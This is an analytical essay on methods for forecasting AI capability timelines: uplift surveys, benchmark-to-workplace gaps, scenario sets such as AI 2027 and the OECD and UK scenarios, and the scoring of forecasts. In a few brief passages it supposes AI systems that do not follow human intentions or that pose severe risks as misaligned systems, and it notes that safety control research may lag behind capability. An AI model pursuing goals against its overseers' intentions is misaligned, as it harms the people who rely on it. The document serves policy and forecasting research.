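The end point matters much less than it did with time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, delays the forecast date by less than four months. The starting point is now the larger problem. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 in an April survey. In the table, those starting points lead to dates 31 months apart.

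The doubling time also comes largely from surveys. Anthropic's staff reported that their uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part above 1 therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this doubling time because a model released near the end of the period was unusually good for its date. They argue that employees' exaggeration doesn't distort the trend unless it is getting worse. That is true if people overstate the part above 1 by a constant factor, but not if they overstate their total speed. For example, halving both answers would turn 1.25 into 0.63, which would mean that AI had been slowing them down.

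Steady growth to an uplift of 20 is a strong assumption too. In an invented example, an engineer needs 100 minutes for a typical task. With AI, the engineer spends 20 minutes giving instructions and checking, then does the whole task by hand in the 30% of cases where the AI fails. The average is 20 + 30 = 50 minutes, an uplift of 2. Halving the failure rate raises the uplift to 2.9, but even a perfect AI can't raise it above 5 unless the engineer spends less time giving instructions and checking. To reach an uplift of 20, the engineer could spend an average of only five minutes per task, including any work redone by hand.

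An AC would be worth all of a company's software engineers, so a more direct measurement is to ask what people would give up to keep their AI. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. These answers are only loosely comparable to the definition of an AC, since a team includes people who do more than write code and nobody had to carry out the trade. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports another internal poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. AI is therefore worth more than one extra colleague but less than the whole engineering staff.

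The third way to set the threshold is by revenue, which covers messy work as well as work a computer can grade, because customers pay for both. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, reached an annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and the supply of chips, and it doesn't reflect models that a company keeps for itself. Nobody knows how much revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. If the estimate is off by a factor of ten, the forecast date moves by a year for a company whose revenue grows tenfold annually, and by 22 months for one whose revenue grows 3.5-fold.

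All three methods gave Lifland and colleagues similar dates, which they found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be between three separate forecasts, because each method sets only the effective compute that an AC needs. The rest of the model is the same, and the same people chose the uncertain values.

### The gap between benchmarks and the workplace

Whether a company prefers AI to its engineers depends on the work the company actually does. Anson Ho (2025) raised this issue early on in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, asking why, if AI could do most one-hour tasks, billions of people were still writing emails, most of which take less than an hour.

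Companies have since published internal data. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam gives 80% horizons of 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. He compares these with horizons estimated from capability scores, which are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The difference is a little over five doublings, which would take about 21 months if each doubling took four months, and about three years if each took seven.

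A gap between AI performance on METR's tasks and on real work is unsurprising, given how METR describes the tasks. Witkin lists several differences from real work that METR acknowledged. The tasks are scored automatically and involve no other agents, few limit the resources available, and few punish a single mistake. METR also found that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it. Software that is easy to check may be better treated as a separate category. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* treats it this way and reports that AI can already complete very large projects of this kind.

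Inside OpenAI, the agents' success rate also depends heavily on the kind of work. Besides the 79% for monitoring training runs and the 25% for serving code, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure. An average over these therefore depends on the mix of work researchers are doing that month.

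METR times generally skilled programmers, and Naam says an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates of human time describe its own experts, a tenfold correction would cut the gaps to factors of about 3.3 and 4.1, or two doublings. Forecasters may also have allowed for the difference already. One working year on METR's scale, divided by 33, is about 60 hours of OpenAI's kind of work. A forecaster who sets the threshold at a year partly because benchmark tasks are tidy, and then delays the date again because of Naam's gap, counts the same problem twice.

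Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. We can roughly check this using OpenAI's published success rates if we represent each range of task lengths by its midpoint and assume METR's S-shaped formula holds.

| 2026 | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

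On these figures, the 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double, which supports Naam. The 50% horizon would double every five months, close to the benchmark trend. So the gap may be widening quickly for work that needs high reliability, but barely at all for work where a 50% success rate is enough. The 80% figures are weaker because they lie well below the task lengths used to calculate them.

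Unclear instructions from the researcher could produce this pattern. Suppose they make 15% of tasks impossible. A model then has to succeed at 94% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall. With Claude Opus 4.6's β of 0.6, that cuts the 80% horizon to about a tenth, but the 50% horizon by less than half. Naam adjusts for ambiguous and unsolvable tasks and says his conclusions hardly change. The result still depends on how many such tasks there are, and if there are many, an 80% horizon is a poor measure of a model.

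The mix of tasks changes too. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that part of its improvement might come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, in which case real progress was even slower. But people may also hand over harder tasks of the same length as they learn to trust the agents, and then success rates understate the models' gains. OpenAI wrote in September that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer work. Google has published figures for only one period, so they can't show a trend.

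Naam is right that we shouldn't treat hours of benchmark tasks as equivalent to hours of office work. His evidence that the gap between the two is growing is weaker, since it covers one company over a few months.

### Multiplying the steps

Even a forecaster who could convert scores to levels perfectly would still need several levels to arrive on time. If four steps each have an 80% chance, given that the ones before them happened, the chance of the whole path is

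0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

A story can be more likely wrong than right even when each of its steps is likely. If each step has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, a four-step story has a 41% chance of being right, and a fifth step lowers that to 33%.

Defenders of a detailed forecast often answer that the steps aren't independent. In AI, the obvious link is a feedback loop in which each model speeds up the development of the next, as Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* If this loop is strong, several levels should come early together.

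Suppose there is a 75% chance that the loop is strong, in which case each step has a 95% chance of arriving on time. If the loop is weak, each has 35%. Before anything happens, every step on its own has a chance of 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 80%, as before. But the chance of all four is now

0.75 × 0.95⁴ + 0.25 × 0.35⁴ = 0.61

The figure is higher because each step that arrives on time is evidence of a strong loop. After the first step arrives on time, the chance that the second will too rises to 88%, then to 92% for the third and 94% for the fourth. If a single cause decided every step, the whole path would have an 80% chance, which is the maximum because a path can't be more likely than its least likely step.

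A shared cause is a reason to raise the 41% only if the 80% is the probability of each step taken separately. In the first calculation, the 80% was already conditional on the earlier steps, so the 41% already accounts for any shared cause.

A shared cause also makes it more likely that all four steps are late. If the steps are independent, the chance of this is 0.16%. In the example with the loop it is 4.5%, nearly thirty times as high. Someone who relies on the link to defend a mainline should therefore also expect that, if the first level is late, the others probably will be too.

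The AI Futures Project's November forecast contains a link of this kind. Its members expect a SAR in 2027 and, as quoted by Zvi, give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. TED-AI can do all white-collar work, including AI research, so a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of a SAR in 2027 and a 50% chance of TED-AI before 2028 must think that, if a SAR arrives in 2027, there is a 71% chance of TED-AI before 2028. TED-AI would then follow the SAR within a year, and on average much sooner. In August, Lifland and colleagues had already made such quick successions less likely in their model by accounting for the training a company must do before it benefits from better methods.

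### The order of levels

The definitions of the levels determine part of their order. TED-AI can't come before a SAR, and superintelligence can't come before TED-AI, because each includes what the previous level can do. A SAR that could replace the best human researchers would presumably be able to write their code, so an AC comes first or at the same time. These constraints come from the definitions, not from evidence about AI, so they would hold even if all four levels arrived in the same week or none ever did.

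The skills behind the levels are harder to put in order. In the AI Futures Model, AI automates coding before research taste, and the reports from OpenAI mostly fit that order. Pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, according to Infobae. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, some described working out ideas in conversation with the company's coding assistant. One said that the main idea was their own but only worked well after the assistant suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

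The order could still reverse for the last part of each skill. AI has solved open problems in mathematics, which takes original ideas, while OpenAI's agents still failed at three-quarters of the serving code they tried to write. If good research ideas come before reliable engineering, research could speed up a great deal before any company has an AC, and reaching that level would come too late to warn anyone of the speedup.

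Task length is a poor guide to the order in which AI gains capabilities across different fields. The METR author estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Even within software, OpenAI found on a benchmark of freelance jobs that a task's price, which should roughly track the hours it takes, did not correlate with a model's success rate. The METR author doesn't know why.

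A company can also say AI has reached a level while it still fails at much of the work. In September OpenAI said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October its agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. Both statements can be true, because agents can complete some long tasks without completing most of them. A forecast of the intern's arrival could have been right, or wrong by many months, depending on which success rate the forecaster had in mind.

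For safety, the order that matters most may be the order in which abilities develop within a single level. A SAR could speed up research on both making AI more capable and keeping it under control, but the definition doesn't specify which it will do better. Pachocki expects AI to contribute significantly to both, but thinks progress on control is unlikely to be fast enough for companies to make full use of the acceleration in pretraining.

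## Stating the forecast as one path, a distribution or a set of scenarios

A forecaster who has attached dates to capability levels can publish the result as a single path, a probability for each range of dates, or a set of scenarios. The right form depends on how far ahead the forecast extends and what readers will use it for.

### Averaging over the curves

The reanalysis *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* gives separate dates for each shape of curve. *Bayesian model averaging* combines them into one distribution:

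P(T) = w₁ × P₁(T) + w₂ × P₂(T) + w₃ × P₃(T)

P₁(T) is the chance of reaching a given time horizon by date T if shape 1 is right, and w₁ is the probability that it is right. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to exponential growth, 40% to superexponential growth (the quadratic curve) and 20% to a saturating curve. If we treat each date range in the reanalysis as a bell curve, the averages come out like this:

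| Date reached | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 or earlier | 25% | 1% |
| 2028 | 48% | 5% |
| 2029 | 7% | 15% |
| 2030 | – | 14% |
| 2031 | – | 12% |
| 2032 | – | 25% |
| 2033 | – | 8% |
| Never | 20% | 20% |

The two rising curves reach the one-month mark only ten months apart, so nearly all the probability that isn't on "never" falls within about two years. They reach the 125-year mark further apart, so the distribution there has two humps, one around 2029 and 2030 and another in 2032. A fifth of the probability is on "never" in both columns because the saturating curve in the reanalysis levels off too early to reach either mark. That fifth is probably too high for the one-month mark, since growth could also level off somewhere between a month and 125 years.

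A distribution with two humps is hard to summarise in one date. If the forecaster drops the saturating curve and splits the weight equally between the quadratic and exponential curves, the median for the 125-year mark is July 2031. That is close to the end of the quadratic curve's range and the start of the exponential's, so it is an unlikely date whichever curve is right.

The weights matter a great deal, and the data do little to determine them. Bayes' rule multiplies each shape's prior probability by the probability that the shape gives to the data. The shapes fit about equally well, so the weights stay roughly where the forecaster set them. As the post's author puts it, "Your priors rule here." The small differences in fit shouldn't decide the weights, because they depend too much on which models are included. The scores are logarithmic, so Bayes' rule would turn the gap of up to six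 points between the curves into odds of e⁶, or about 400 to 1. With METR's older models included, the gap is only three points, or about 20 to 1.

The choice of curves also affects the result. Two of the four in the reanalysis are superexponential, so someone who gave all four equal weight would put 50% on superexponential growth without any argument for it. The author calls the quadratic curve a somewhat arbitrary choice, and included the saturating one "because, well, why not?" Averaging also gives no probability to a shape that nobody fitted, such as growth that stays exponential until AI does most AI research and then speeds up.

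So the weights on the scenarios have to come from arguments about causes. METR (2026) gives an argument for superexponential growth, which is that an AGI could presumably do tasks of any length. The limits on spending and staff are reasons to expect growth to level off.

### Which claims pass the dominance test

A mainline forecast is dominant only if it keeps more than half the probability under any reasonable assumptions. The weights are the most debatable assumptions here, so the table varies them.

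| Weights: exponential / superexponential / saturating | One month by end of 2029 | 125 years by end of 2030 | 125 years in 2031–2033 | 125 years never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 40 / 20 | 80% | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| 60 / 20 / 20 | 80% | 18% | 62% | 20% |
| 20 / 60 / 20 | 80% | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| 30 / 30 / 40 | 60% | 26% | 34% | 40% |

The claim "a one-month horizon by the end of 2029" passes in every row. It would fail only if the saturating curve got at least half the weight, and few people argue for that much. Even Ge and colleagues, who called the first version of their paper *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), wrote in it that it was not clear progress would plateau. The more precise claim that the horizon will reach a month during 2028 fails on the original weights, which give it a probability of 48%.

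Only a vague claim about the 125-year mark passes in every row. The claim that AI will reach the mark by the end of 2033 has an 80% chance of being true under the first three sets of weights. But it covers reaching the mark in either 2029 or 2033, and anyone planning for AI needs to know which to expect.

On these figures, a forecaster can reasonably give a single path up to the one-month mark. Beyond it, an accurate summary is either the distribution with both peaks or one scenario for each peak.

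### AI 2027 as a modal path

*AI 2027* goes well past the point where Kokotajlo and colleagues thought trends were a good guide. They based their account of 2025 and 2026 largely on straight-line trends in computing power, algorithmic improvements and benchmark scores. From 2027, AI speeds up AI research in their story, and within a year it goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything. They thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, and so take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

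The date in the title was the authors' *modal year*, the single most likely one, and their medians were later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the story came out in April 2025, and Lifland's was 2031. A mode usually comes before the median in forecasts like this because AI can arrive decades later than expected but only a few years earlier. For example, suppose a forecaster gives AGI these chances:

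| 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 15% | 13% | 10% | 8% | 48% |

A forecaster might give 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, with a median in 2030 and a 21% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. A story set in 2027 would depict that forecaster's most likely year and still be faster than the median. Scott Alexander similarly suggested in Astral Codex Ten that readers think of *AI 2027* as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

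Lifland's median was also later because he allowed for the team's own models being wrong or leaving something out. Two versions had put a superhuman coder, an AI that does the best programmers' work faster and cheaply, in 2027 and 2028. He put it in 2030 and added a year to get to AGI. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team started writing in early 2024, and it moved to 2028 two months before publication. The team kept the story's original date partly for convenience, and Lifland told AXRP that shifting the whole timeline would have been a lot of work.

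Many readers took the story's date, 2027, for the team's median forecast. In early 2026 several newspapers compared that date with the team's newer medians and reported a long delay, and the AI Futures Project published a correction. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, but the delay looked about a year longer when measured from 2027.

*AI 2027* departs in places from a pure modal path. The team tried to avoid a story in which nothing strange happens, and Lifland now thinks they should have included more strange events. They also made themselves choose specific outcomes where they had no confident view. For instance, they had to give the AIs in the story particular goals, which Lifland recalls thinking had a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

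### What the detail is for

AI 2027 defends its detail mainly as a way of finding mistakes. The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises in which people played companies and governments. According to the project's About Us page, every exercise went differently. Some ended with AI that follows human intentions, others with AI that doesn't, and a few in a world war.

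AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes testing policies in the same way. Anyone who recommends a policy should try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes things better, asking at each step what happens next and whether everyone is following their incentives. While writing its own story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has a superhuman coder, the group realised that neither country would have the technology to check that the other was complying. It then added a crash programme for verification technology earlier in the story and changed its real policy priorities to match.

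A story used this way doesn't have to be likely. If nobody can write a plausible story in which a policy works, that is a strong reason to doubt the policy, even if each attempted story had only a 2% chance of coming true. The group accepts that producing a plausible story is much weaker evidence in the policy's favor. It compares the requirement to asking a construction company for blueprints, which help to reject bad bids but don't guarantee a good building. Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040* describes the project's 2026 follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as a policy pathway to delaying superintelligence, so that story recommends a course of events instead of predicting one.

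A single story is a poor way to communicate uncertainty. It's awkward to write in a story that the government nationalises AI "with 38% probability", so readers can't tell a guess from a near-certainty. *AI 2027* has two endings, partly because its authors worried that one would make them look overconfident. But the endings branch only after AI has automated most AI research, so neither shows what happens if progress is slow.

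### Why vivid stories persuade

People often find a story more believable when it has more detail, even though added detail can only make it less likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with 115 people, mostly professional analysts, at a 1982 forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension.

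The second answer shouldn't be higher, since every future that contains both events also contains the suspension. Giving the higher answer is called the *conjunction fallacy*. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that an invasion gives the suspension a cause, which makes the longer version a better story, and people use the quality of a story to judge how likely it is.

Critics of similar experiments argue that people may have taken the shorter option to exclude the extra detail. That explanation is less convincing for the forecasting experiment, because each participant saw only one version.

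But the experiment doesn't show which group was wrong about the suspension. The analysts who read about Poland may have overestimated the danger, or those who didn't may have failed to think of the most likely way for relations to break down. A reader of *AI 2027* could be in either position. If they had never considered that AI might speed up AI research, the story gives them a reason to raise their probability of superhuman AI by 2030, but not to think that it will happen in 2027, after China steals an American company's model, and in the order described. Those details describe only one of many possible routes, and each added step makes the whole sequence less likely.

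Scenarios can also mislead the people who write them. The AI Futures Project warns that people rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them (psychologists call this the *simulation heuristic*), and that someone who has spent months on one scenario can imagine it very easily. It recommends policies that would also work in other plausible futures. A simpler precaution is to write down the outcome's probability before reading or writing the scenario, and to justify any later change with an argument rather than a scene from the story.

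### The OECD's four classes

Scenario sets avoid tying readers to one path. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, defines scenario planning as evaluating strategies across several plausible futures.

Hobbs and colleagues built their set of scenarios for the OECD from a literature review, interviews with nine AI experts and standard foresight methods. Each class of scenario has its own rule for how METR's time horizon grows. The last column shows what each rule gives for software tasks, starting from GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes in August 2025 and a doubling time of seven months.

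| Class | Rule | 50% horizon in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Stops at twice the 2025 level | 4.6 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | About 60 hours |
| Progress continues | Doubling time stays the same | About a month |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Past a month by early 2029 |

The team calls the 10% "relatively arbitrary" and shows how much the arrival date depends on it. If each doubling took 30% less time than the last, the capabilities in the accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027. At 3% they would arrive in 2034, and with no acceleration in 2037. The 2030 date for human-level AI comes from a number the team picked to illustrate acceleration, but a reader could easily take it as a consequence of acceleration itself.

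The team also describes two variants of each class, such as an AI that can do most professional work but forgets what it learns, and one that works well only on a computer. These variants are useful because they describe mixes of abilities that no change in the doubling time would produce.

The paper gives the classes no probabilities, so it is hard to judge the forecast by what happens. Claude Opus 4.5 passed the stalled class's 4.6 hours in November 2025, before the paper appeared. This would count somewhat against the team's judgement if they had given a halt at that level a 25% chance, and in their favour if they had given it 2%.

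### The UK government's five scenarios

The Government Office for Science built its original set of scenarios from uncertainties instead of a trend. In 2023, with help from more than 70 experts, it chose the five uncertain factors that would matter most, such as AI capability and international cooperation. It defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Staff then checked every outcome against every other and removed combinations that didn't make sense together, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

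The June 2026 update has six factors, because labour displacement now has its own, and again five scenarios:

- In **Slow Burn**, AI progress slows, few organisations adopt it widely, and security measures contain most harms.
- In **Open Frontier**, progress also slows, but people use AI much more, and harms are harder to contain.
- In **Augmented Growth**, progress continues, people stay involved in most tasks, and the economy booms.
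- In **Transformation Economy**, progress continues, AI replaces many workers, and most of the profits go abroad.
- In **Take-Off**, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and misaligned systems pose severe risks.

This method is better than the OECD's at showing that similar capabilities can lead to very different societies. For a forecast of capability alone, though, it offers only three trajectories.

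The Office puts likelihoods outside the scope of its report. Adding them would also be difficult because the scenarios aren't mutually exclusive. The Office says the real future will include elements of each and may move from one to another. To give the Slow Burn scenario a probability, someone would first have to define how closely events must match it. They would also need a category for futures that match none of the five scenarios.

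Unlike a forecast, a set of scenarios chosen to be as diverse as possible, as in the experts' vote, will include some unlikely futures and leave out likely ones that resemble a scenario already chosen. That makes sense for testing a policy, but the share of scenarios with a given outcome doesn't measure its probability. Readers may still treat it that way. Progress slows in two of the five British scenarios, which they could misread as a 40% chance, and slows or stops in two of the OECD's four classes, which they could misread as 50%.

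In the press release *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, the Brussels-based think tank Centre for Future Generations goes further, arguing that business as usual is impossible because all five of its scenarios involve significant transformation. One of them, described in its *Advanced AI possible futures*, is a plateau in which AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow roles, so the claim doesn't depend on fast progress. The conclusion may well be right, because existing AI systems could change a great deal once more people use them. But five chosen scenarios can't show that business as usual is impossible unless they cover everything that could happen.

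### The climate dispute over probabilities

Climate scientists have argued about the same problem. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions and declined to rank them by likelihood. Its 2001 report projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100, a range that combined differences between the scenarios with differences between climate models.

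Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, objected in *What Is "Dangerous" Climate Change?* (2001) to presenting a range of warming scenarios without probabilities. He argued that policymakers need to know whether 5.8°C of warming is a remote possibility or a substantial risk, and that they can't learn this from the range alone. He also argued that if the experts who built the scenarios won't estimate how likely each one is, people who know less will, often by assuming that all are equally likely.

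Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in *Identifying Dangers in an Uncertain Future* (2001). They wrote that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated experiments and measured frequencies. Nobody can rerun the twenty-first century, and its emissions depend on what people decide. They feared that expert guesses would create a false sense of precision and lead people to dismiss real uncertainty.

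Events soon supported Schneider's prediction about users. In the same year, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated all the scenarios as equally likely and published a 90% range of 1.7 to 4.9°C for warming. Later, many researchers used the IPCC's highest emissions pathway as "business as usual". Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticized this in *Nature* in 2020 because such high emissions had become increasingly unlikely.

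The appeal to frequencies is also weaker than it seems. People routinely give probabilities for one-off events such as elections and wars, and others can check whether events a forecaster gave a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

The argument about human choices is harder to answer. When a minister asks how likely high emissions are, the answer depends partly on what ministers will do. If a forecaster says that a dangerous outcome is unlikely because governments will act, governments may conclude that they don't need to. The usual solution is to make the probability conditional on a policy. Lifland and colleagues, for example, forecast dates assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The British scenarios also leave out any response by the UK government, so the Office could in principle have given each trajectory a probability on that condition. Sarma and colleagues want more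 conditional forecasts, because officials learn little from a 20% chance of some event unless they also know how their decisions would change it.

### Ranges of probability

Some philosophers and statisticians take a middle position. Someone who can't choose between a probability of 20% and one of 40% can use *imprecise probabilities*, which represent their belief by a set of distributions instead of one. Each claim then has a lower and an upper probability, which are the smallest and largest probabilities it has under any distribution in the set.

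For example, suppose a forecaster thinks that the saturating curve deserves between 10% and 40%, and that superexponential growth deserves between a quarter and three-quarters of whatever is left. The earlier claims then have these ranges:

| Claim | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| One-month horizon by end of 2029 | 60% | 90% |
| 125-year horizon by end of 2030 | 13% | 59% |
| 125-year horizon in 2031–2033 | 21% | 70% |
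| 125-year horizon never | 10% | 40% |

This makes the dominance test exact. A mainline is dominant if its lower probability is above 50%, and only the claim in the first row qualifies. The ranges also show that the forecaster is much less sure about the 125-year mark than the single average of "35% by the end of 2030" suggests.

The bounds of a range are still a matter of judgement, and someone who can't defend 20% may find it no easier to defend 10% and 40%. Ranges can also make it harder to decide how to act. Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) shows this with a pair of bets, adapted here to AI forecasting. One bet pays $12 if AI reaches the 125-year mark by the end of 2030 and costs $10 if it doesn't. The other pays $12 if AI doesn't reach the mark by then and costs $10 if it does. Taking both guarantees a profit of $2. But if the forecaster's probability is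 anywhere from 13% to 59%, each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other, so the forecaster may turn down the first and then the second. Elga concludes that rational people need a single number. Defenders of ranges can answer that a sensible person would consider the two bets together, but they then need a rule for doing so in less obvious cases.

### Robust decision making

In *robust decision making*, analysts wait to assign probabilities until a decision depends on them. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out the method in the RAND book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with the available plans instead of a forecast. They use a computer model to test each plan in hundreds or thousands of futures with different values for the uncertain quantities. For each future, they record the plan's *regret*, which is how much worse it does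 than the best plan for that future.

The analysts then look for what the high-regret futures have in common. Lempert and David Groves did this with a water agency in Southern California and found that its plan would do badly if, among other things, the climate became drier and less rain soaked into the groundwater. Such a description is also a scenario, but the analysts find it by searching for the plan's weaknesses instead of imagining it beforehand. The agency can change the plan to address the weakness and test it again. The analysts use probabilities at the end, for a narrower question such as whether a drier climate is likely enough to justify the cost of preparing for it.

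The method suits AI policy in some ways. A ministry might find that its plan fails only if AI automates AI research before 2030, and people who disagree about everything after that date could still discuss whether that has more than a 10% chance of happening. But the method needs a model that shows how each plan performs in each future. Water engineers have such models, whereas nobody has a tested model of what an AI regulator achieves in a year when research speeds up tenfold.

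Critics object that the method still relies on probabilities, which are hidden in the choice of futures. If a plan fails in 100 of 500 simulated futures, readers will think of a 20% chance of failure, though the share depends on the range the analysts chose for each quantity. A handful of written scenarios has the same problem, because leaving a future out has the same effect on the choice of plan as giving it zero probability. Defenders can reply that they are looking for the conditions under which a plan fails, which don't depend on how many futures meet them. This is a good answer as long as the ranges are wide enough to include those conditions.

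### Choosing a plan

In this invented example, the three forms of forecast lead to different decisions. A government department wants trained AI inspectors in place before AI can do the work of an Automated Coder, which it assumes corresponds to the 125-year mark. It can run a five-year training programme, run a crash programme with expensive hires, or train a small group now and pay for the option to expand. The table scores each plan in points, after costs.

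| Plan | Growth speeds up (mark reached about 2030) | Growth stays exponential (about 2032) | Growth levels off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year programme | 10 | 100 | 40 | 80 |
| Crash programme | 90 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Staged programme | 65 | 75 | 60 | 25 |

If the department plans for exponential growth as its single expected path, it will choose the five-year programme, which scores 100 points under that growth. If it uses the distribution of 40% exponential, 40% superexponential and 20% saturating, it will choose the staged programme, which averages 68 points against 52 for each of the others. It will also choose the staged programme if it uses no probabilities and minimises its largest regret. With the ranges from the previous table, the staged programme's average never falls below 64 points, while the five-year programme's can fall to 33.

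The plan built around the mainline may not be the best choice, even when the mainline has more than half the probability. If the other two futures are equally likely, the five-year programme is best only when exponential growth has more than a 60% chance. At 55%, the staged programme scores higher, 69 points to 66, because the five-year programme loses so much when growth speeds up.

The staged programme depends on expanding in time, so the department has to decide in advance what would trigger the expansion. Sarma and colleagues recommend tying such decisions to observable events, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. The one-month horizon could also serve as a trigger, since reaching it early would be some evidence that growth is speeding up. On the average dates, the department would then have about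 two years before the 125-year mark.

The table also shows that the choice of scenarios can change the decision. If the department leaves out the future in which growth speeds up because it seems far-fetched, the five-year programme's largest regret drops from 80 to 20, below the staged programme's 25, and it becomes the robust choice. If exponential growth is twice as likely as levelling off, the five-year programme has the higher average only when the chance of growth speeding up is below about 15%. A department that leaves that future out should be able to argue that the chance of it is below that level.

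## Scoring past forecasts

The department in the last example would want to know how earlier forecasts turned out before relying on any of these. A single path can be scored on how early or late it was, but a distribution needs a score that shows whether it was too narrow or too wide. A set of scenarios may not contain any claim that a scorer can check.

### How to score each kind of forecast

For a path, the simplest score is the *error in pace*. The scorer takes the level that some measure has reached and compares how long the path took to get there with how long it really took:

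pace = time the path took / time events took

If a forecast path allowed six months for a series of events and they took nine, progress is running at 67% of the forecast pace. Dividing the path's remaining time by that pace gives a corrected date, assuming the remaining events happen in the forecast order.

One test of a forecast distribution is *interval coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's intervals. In *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) call a forecaster overconfident if the intervals contain fewer outcomes than they should. Detecting overconfidence takes many forecasts. In a set of ten, a forecaster with perfect 80% intervals will still capture six or fewer outcomes about 12% of the time. A forecaster whose "80%" intervals really cover only 60% of outcomes will capture eight or more about 17% of the time.

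Coverage is also easy to game. A forecaster could reach exactly 80% coverage by giving extremely wide intervals on eight questions and extremely narrow ones on two. Forecasters therefore also need a score that rewards narrow distributions when they are right.

A *proper scoring rule* does both. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define it as one under which forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe. For yes-or-no questions, the best-known example is the Brier score:

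score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A person who believes an event has a 10% chance expects a score of 0.09 for forecasting 10%, and 0.10 for forecasting either 0% or 20%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports forecasts from a 2022 tournament. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did reach that level. Experts gave it 8.6%. The superforecasters' score is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. One question isn't enough to discredit either group, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once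 in 43 tries.

Scores also depend on how hard the questions were. Gneiting and Raftery describe how weather forecasters adjust for this by comparing each score with the score of a simple reference forecast, such as the average weather for the date. For AI, an obvious reference forecast is that the current trend will continue.

A scenario set without probabilities can't be scored in these ways. The OECD's four classes run from a halt to an acceleration, so almost any outcome fits one of them. The set would be wrong only if something happened that no class covers, and widening the classes makes that less likely. Giving each class 25% wouldn't help much, because the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors across the possible outcomes, would be 0.75 whatever happened. Probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40% and 30% would score 0.50 if progress continued at its old rate and a worse 1.10 if it stalled,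 so the score would depend on the outcome. By contrast, the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted, with its ceiling of about three and a half hours, was clearly wrong within months.

### AI 2027's pace

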